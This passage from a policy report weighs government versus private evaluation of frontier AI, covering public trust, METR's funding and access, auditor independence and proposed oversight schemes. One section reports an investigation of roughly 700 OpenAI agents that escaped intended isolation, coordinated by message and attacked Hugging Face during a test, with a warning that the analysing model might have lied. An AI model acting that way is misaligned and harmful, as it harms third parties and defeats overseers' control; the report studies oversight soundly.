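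These events probably account for much of the recent fall, but the surveys can't prove it, and trust in the agency had already fallen during the Covid pandemic. Since 2023, trust has fallen much more among Democrats than among Republicans, which is consistent with people judging an agency partly by who controls it.

Professional associations kept more of the public's trust. In KFF's September 2025 survey, clear majorities trusted the American Medical Association (AMA) and the American Academy of Pediatrics on vaccines. In late 2025, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whose vaccine advice they would be more likely to accept if the CDC and the AMA disagreed, and considerably more chose the AMA. People can therefore trust a finding less because it comes from a government agency when they think politicians have taken over that agency.

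The CDC polls cover advice as well as evidence, and vaccines had divided Americans for years in a way that AI has not. An AI tester that few people have heard of has less trust to lose, but it also has less trust to sustain it through a crisis. About half the country still had confidence in the CDC after a very bad summer.

Americans who stopped trusting the CDC could turn to their own doctor, or to associations that have represented doctors for generations. People who stopped trusting CAISI would have no AI tester of their own to consult, and no professional body in AI testing is nearly as well known as the American Medical Association.

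## Academic, nonprofit and commercial evaluators as the alternative

A few organisations outside government already test frontier models, and people in the field know them well even if the public doesn't. Some of their staff argue that governments should leave most testing to organisations like theirs and focus on supervising them. If they are right, a public body could lend its authority to AI tests without running them.

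### The case for private auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for this alternative. It proposes that private auditors, both firms and nonprofits, use non-public information to check developers' claims about safety and security. The auditors would examine the whole company, including how it guards its models and makes decisions about risk. Governments would set minimum standards, supervise the auditors and punish negligent ones.

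Brundage and colleagues credit AISI and CAISI with finding problems that developers fixed before release, but they don't want to rely mainly on such bodies, because models change quickly and most governments struggle to hire and keep specialists and to adapt their methods in time. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adds that government bodies may face salary caps and restricted budgets. Private money can arrive faster. The nonprofit research group Epoch AI lists on its *Funders* page a $22.7 million gift in October 2026 from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, more than twice what Congress appropriated for CAISI for the year.

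This argument is stronger against CAISI than against AISI, which has recruited experienced scientists and found flaws that developers' engineers had missed. Moving the work out of government doesn't create more experts. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of developers and their contractors. A private system would have to attract the same people with better pay, or train new ones.

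The argument about power is harder to answer, because a government that regulates AI, buys it and restricts its export has many reasons to prefer one test result to another. In June 2026, for example, the department that imposed export controls on Anthropic's models also housed the government's tester. An outside auditor with the same access could have published a finding that supported or contradicted the decision. Brundage and colleagues think private auditing would spread oversight across institutions that have different incentives and fail in different ways.

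The people making this case have an interest in it. The paper's authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and might get more work under the proposal, though the paper notes that its authors don't necessarily endorse all of it. Miles Brundage, the lead author, formerly headed policy research at OpenAI and now leads AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing and has run a pilot audit, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

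### What private evaluators lack

A private evaluator has no public mandate. A legislature can invite the evaluator's director to testify, but voters can't replace the director or change the organisation's priorities, even indirectly. Brundage and colleagues accept this point. They call a purely private system inadequate and expect governments to provide democratic accountability. They therefore disagree with supporters of state testing mostly about who should run the tests.

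Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that private evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, and that most get no more access than an ordinary customer. They also cite Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, as a warning about auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients. Frontier AI has so few developers that auditors who specialise in it could hardly avoid the same dependence. An auditor with four equally large clients would lose a quarter of its income by offending one of them.

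Even an evaluator that takes no fees may be close to the industry. Kalkar and colleagues cite research describing "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff, who often know one another and think alike about which risks matter. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a writer who wants to prevent AI from causing human extinction, goes further, arguing that outside evaluations have ended up helping the companies. But working for a government doesn't remove this kind of closeness. The essay names AISI, a government body, as a leading evaluator alongside METR and Apollo Research, and several of AISI's senior scientists came from developers.

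### METR's money and access

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), one of the best-known alternatives to government testing, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are likely to lose control of their models. According to its website, its funders include charitable foundations, wealthy individuals and a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED. It also receives government funding from AISI and earns a small part of its income by advising the European Commission's AI Office.

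METR takes no money from AI companies, and its *Why donate?* page also rules out donations from employees of frontier developers. Earlier, Barnes wrote as METR's head in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to gifts from individual employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

AI developers give METR free use of their models, and METR needs their cooperation for most of its work. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. Developers took part in 12 of them. The other three covered Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, which anyone can download.

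METR's terms with AI developers have improved over time. METR said in an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had no formal access commitments from developers. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study the risks from AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) inside their companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes more direct access and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but could not edit its report, according to METR's posts in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. These terms are a real gain, although it is harder for readers to check a conclusion when the company has withheld the evidence for it.

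Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they are in older industries. An evaluator funded by donations avoids the conflict of interest that comes with being paid for evaluations, but its size depends on how much donors give, and donors have their own views on which dangers matter.

Secrecy limits METR's openness much as it limits AISI's. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved in its most sensitive projects may know which developer METR is working with, and they use codenames. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many tests never led to a public report.

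METR has also had security problems. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. They ran up a bill of about $600,000 over three weeks before anyone noticed, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. In May, other attackers tried to reach internal data but failed. METR (2026) considered both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. AISI, a government tester, had its own security failure in July. But developers most fear the theft of unreleased models, and a small nonprofit may find it harder than a state to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

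### The investigation at OpenAI

METR's best-known report shows what these terms mean in practice. After its agents attacked Hugging Face during a cyber test in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work on its premises to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

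The investigators worked by invitation and took no fee, but OpenAI gave them free use of about $400,000 worth of its models to analyse the data. CAISI's entire $10 million annual appropriation would pay for 25 such analyses, with nothing left for staff. An evaluator paying full price for this work would need far more money than METR's avoidance of fees might suggest.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already published as suitable for such an inquiry. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had encouraged the bad behaviour. The agreement left out several matters of public interest, including whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the security breach had spread and whether the planned remedies would work. It also excluded later break-ins to OpenAI's own systems.

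The investigators read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI said it had deactivated.

At first they had two days and about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. When they pointed out gaps in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied many more. They then traced a random sample of 100 messages to their senders and concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board. They could check what OpenAI gave them only because OpenAI kept agreeing to their requests.

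The volume of material also made the evaluators dependent on an OpenAI model. Three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. METR warned that the model had made mistakes and tended to adopt the attackers' point of view, and that it might have lied without anyone noticing. A government tester with the same deadline would have had the same problem, though it might have been able to set a later one.

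OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's published report. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report. METR made some edits in response to OpenAI's feedback on emphasis and tone. METR had secured the right to describe the general terms of the engagement. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

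In a footnote, METR wrote that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It said these concerns "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, although it stood by its substantive conclusions. Few testers admit such pressure, and the admission makes METR more trustworthy. It is also direct evidence that a tester that refuses a developer's money can still have reason to be careful about offending the developer.

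News outlets generally treated the work as independent. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, covered it alongside OpenAI's own report and pointed out what OpenAI still hadn't disclosed. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) presented it as an independent review showing that the incident was much larger than previously believed. The newspaper also said the attack lasted six days, whereas METR dated it from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* said that the outside assessment had informed the company's own analysis. One investigator's personal essay, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack "a major warning shot" in its subtitle.

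Journalists evidently took METR seriously even though it had no public mandate. Its main findings were also embarrassing for OpenAI, which makes them easier to believe than a reassuring report on the same terms would have been. The coverage doesn't show whether ordinary readers believed the report, or whether they would have believed a government's report more.

A public investigator with legal powers could have chosen its own questions and published without OpenAI's consent, but the United States had none for AI. CAISI also relied on voluntary access, and officials had reportedly told it in June to stop publishing its model assessments, so that summer a nonprofit working on a developer's terms was a better source of public information than the official tester.

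### The conditions for independence

An evaluator's independence requires more than declining a developer's money. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets out three requirements. Evaluators must be able to use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence. They need the practical means to run and repeat tests. They also need institutions stable enough to continue the work when new models appear.

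Adan and colleagues distinguish control over a test's design from control over the resources it needs, such as computing power, data, funding and access to the model. University groups often control the design but not the resources. Developers and cloud companies offer academics free credits but can withdraw them, so Adan and colleagues count credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. They count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own for as long as it lasts. Researchers who probe a company's model also risk losing their access or receiving legal threats.

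They applied this scheme to 12 African projects that evaluated AI models or ways of testing them. Evaluators who designed the work but did not control the resources were at most partially independent. The sample is small and includes only projects with enough public documentation to study. Still, the same pattern appears in METR's work at OpenAI. METR had a large say in the questions and methods, but OpenAI supplied the data and computing power and decided how long the visit would last.

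Public ownership doesn't guarantee independence either. In a 2025 joint exercise by several countries' institutes, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote test tasks about fraud and translated material into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. Adan and colleagues cite the European Commission's AI Office as an example of the reverse, a body that runs tests others designed.

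AISI meets more of the conditions than METR does, because it has a large budget and its own computing power, but developers can still deny either of them access. A legislature could guarantee access for private evaluators as well as public ones. MINT Research cites AVERI's observation that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires companies that sign it to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time.

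Adan and colleagues leave legitimacy out of their framework. An evaluator could meet all its conditions and deserve to be believed, but have no right to decide how much danger the public should accept.

### Who selects, pays and dismisses the evaluator

American lawmakers and companies have proposed many arrangements for outside testing. In most of them, the developer would keep control over its evaluator.

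| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Embedded evaluators | Developer | Developer, in some cases | Developer, by ending access |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developer, if it wants an evaluation | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Developer, within rules on competence and independence | Developer | Presumably the developer |
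| Draft Great American AI Act | Presumably the developer, from evaluators with a licence | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer, while CAISI controls licences |
| Federation of American Scientists' proposal | Pentagon | Federal government | Presumably the Pentagon |
| Pooled fund, in Kalkar and colleagues | Independent fund administrator | Developers, through compulsory fees | Fund administrator, while an oversight body controls the right to evaluate |

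Kalkar and colleagues compare arrangements like the White House accord to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. Agencies that wanted repeat business had a reason to rate generously. AI companies that hire their own auditors could shop around in the same way.

The "embedded" evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 would work inside the companies with privileges like those of employees. That should solve much of the access problem, and would probably let evaluators see things that a visitor would not think to request. But it would not change who can remove them. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing findings have already raised doubts about the evaluators' independence. Anthropic has also joined with the consulting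 firm Accenture to create an evaluation business. Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate, a rule that matters more for a large consulting firm than for a small nonprofit.

California's two laws are mostly about who may call themselves an evaluator. Under SB 813, organisations can earn an official designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. SB 813 doesn't require developers to get an evaluation, but its designation could help readers tell serious evaluators from careless ones if the state checks evaluators' work as well as their applications.

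Illinois goes further. From 1 January 2028, it will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research. The auditor must be financially independent of the developer, but the developer still hires it, so even an auditor that owns no shares in the developer may want to be hired again the next year.

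The draft Great American AI Act, released for discussion in June 2026, would have evaluators licensed mainly by CAISI assess frontier models twice a year. It would protect them from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct, which would remove one reason to be careful. Licensing would also give the government a new way to put pressure on evaluators, because officials who dislike an evaluator's findings could refuse to renew its licence. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in July, has a similar scheme under the Commerce Department and carries the same risk. An Ohio bill to create a voluntary scheme would reduce this risk somewhat by naming grounds for withdrawing a licence, such as lost independence or obsolete methods.

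The Federation of American Scientists proposes letting research centres chosen by the Pentagon check the official testing standards. This would replace commercial pressure with political pressure.

### A mixed model

A government could take the choice of evaluator away from the developer without running every test itself. Elected politicians would decide which dangers matter and how much risk is acceptable. A public body would turn those decisions into standards, assign private evaluators to developers, pay them from compulsory fees, and have some of their tests repeated.

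Kalkar and colleagues describe most of how such a system would work. An administrator independent of developers and evaluators would collect the fees and assign the work. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. Evaluators would write down their questions and methods before they began, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over access. If a developer still withheld information, the evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the developer would gain nothing by refusing. Each evaluation would end with a public statement of its scope, result and limits.

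The main precedent cited for this alternative is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed in America and is funded by compulsory fees. The precedent is weaker than it appears because those fees pay for the supervisor, while the companies still choose and pay their own auditors. The trial in Gujarat, where researchers assigned the auditors and paid them from a central fund, is a better model for the whole arrangement.

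Gujarat's repeat measurements would need some adapting because there are so few frontier developers. If six developers each had two assessments a year and a public body repeated a random fifth of them, it would repeat only two or three. An evaluator that carried out two assessments would have only a 36% chance of having at least one repeated (1 − 0.8²), and might risk cutting corners.

Repeating a fifth of the tests within every assessment would work better. If an evaluator had invented the results of 10 tests out of 50, a random sample of 10 would include at least one of them about 92% of the time. This would expose the invention only if repeating a test showed that its original result was false. Results currently vary too much for that, so the people repeating the tests would also have to inspect the original records.

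Repeating an evaluation requires skilled people. Kalkar and colleagues would pay other private evaluators to do it. They would forbid the oversight body to run evaluations, because it might then have to judge its own work. But in a small field, evaluators may later work with or compete against the people whose work they check. A government tester such as AISI could repeat the evaluations instead, as long as a separate body chose the evaluators and handled complaints about them.

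This model would secure most of the normative legitimacy that supporters of state testing want. An accountable body would make the largest value choices openly and answer for the choice of evaluator. Private staff would still make small value choices during the tests, but they would have to record them so that a public body could object. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body overseeing evaluators need not be governmental. A non-governmental overseer would provide less of this legitimacy unless elected politicians still approved the standards, as Brundage and colleagues propose for their "auditor of auditors".

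Outside evaluation would also create new problems. It would lengthen the chain of responsibility, so after a disaster the minister could blame the evaluator, and the evaluator could blame the standard. Officials could also exert political pressure through the choice of evaluator instead of the report, for example by sending a lenient one to a favoured company. Random assignment would make this difficult once there were enough qualified evaluators.

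It is less certain whether people would accept the findings. Americans have told pollsters they prefer independent experts to the government, but no pollster or experimenter has asked about a private evaluator that a public body assigns and pays. Some people might think such an evaluator combines the strengths of both, while others might see it as another contractor working for a government they distrust.

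### Where the state still needs its own staff

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case for direct state testing. A tester can't tell whether a model has answered a question about warhead design correctly without knowing the answer, which is secret. The results can also reveal secrets, because a developer told which of ten designs its model got right would learn which designs work. People with security clearance therefore have to run these tests and control who sees the results. They can be contractors, like those who run America's nuclear weapons laboratories under government supervision, but the government has to be in charge.

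Less of the dangerous knowledge in biology is secret. University and company scientists know a great deal about growing and modifying viruses, and they can test whether a model would help a beginner in a laboratory. Intelligence agencies may know which groups are trying to build a biological weapon and what has stopped them so far, but these scientists are less likely to. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of how they think an attacker might use their models to make such weapons. An outside evaluator could receive these details in confidence, but only the state can add its own intelligence. Private firms can also run most of the tests for cyberattacks, but agencies may know of unpublished security flaws.

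Testing for the risk that developers lose control of their models requires hardly any state secrets. METR has specialised in this work without access to government intelligence, but at OpenAI it lacked the power to demand records and set its own questions. A law could give a private evaluator that power, or let a public body demand the records and pass them to the evaluator.

Governments can often publish little of what they find in the tests that most need state staff. Voters can't judge a classified finding about nuclear weapons, even if the tester is accountable to them in principle. A legislative committee with security clearance and its own technical advisers would have to question the testers on voters' behalf.
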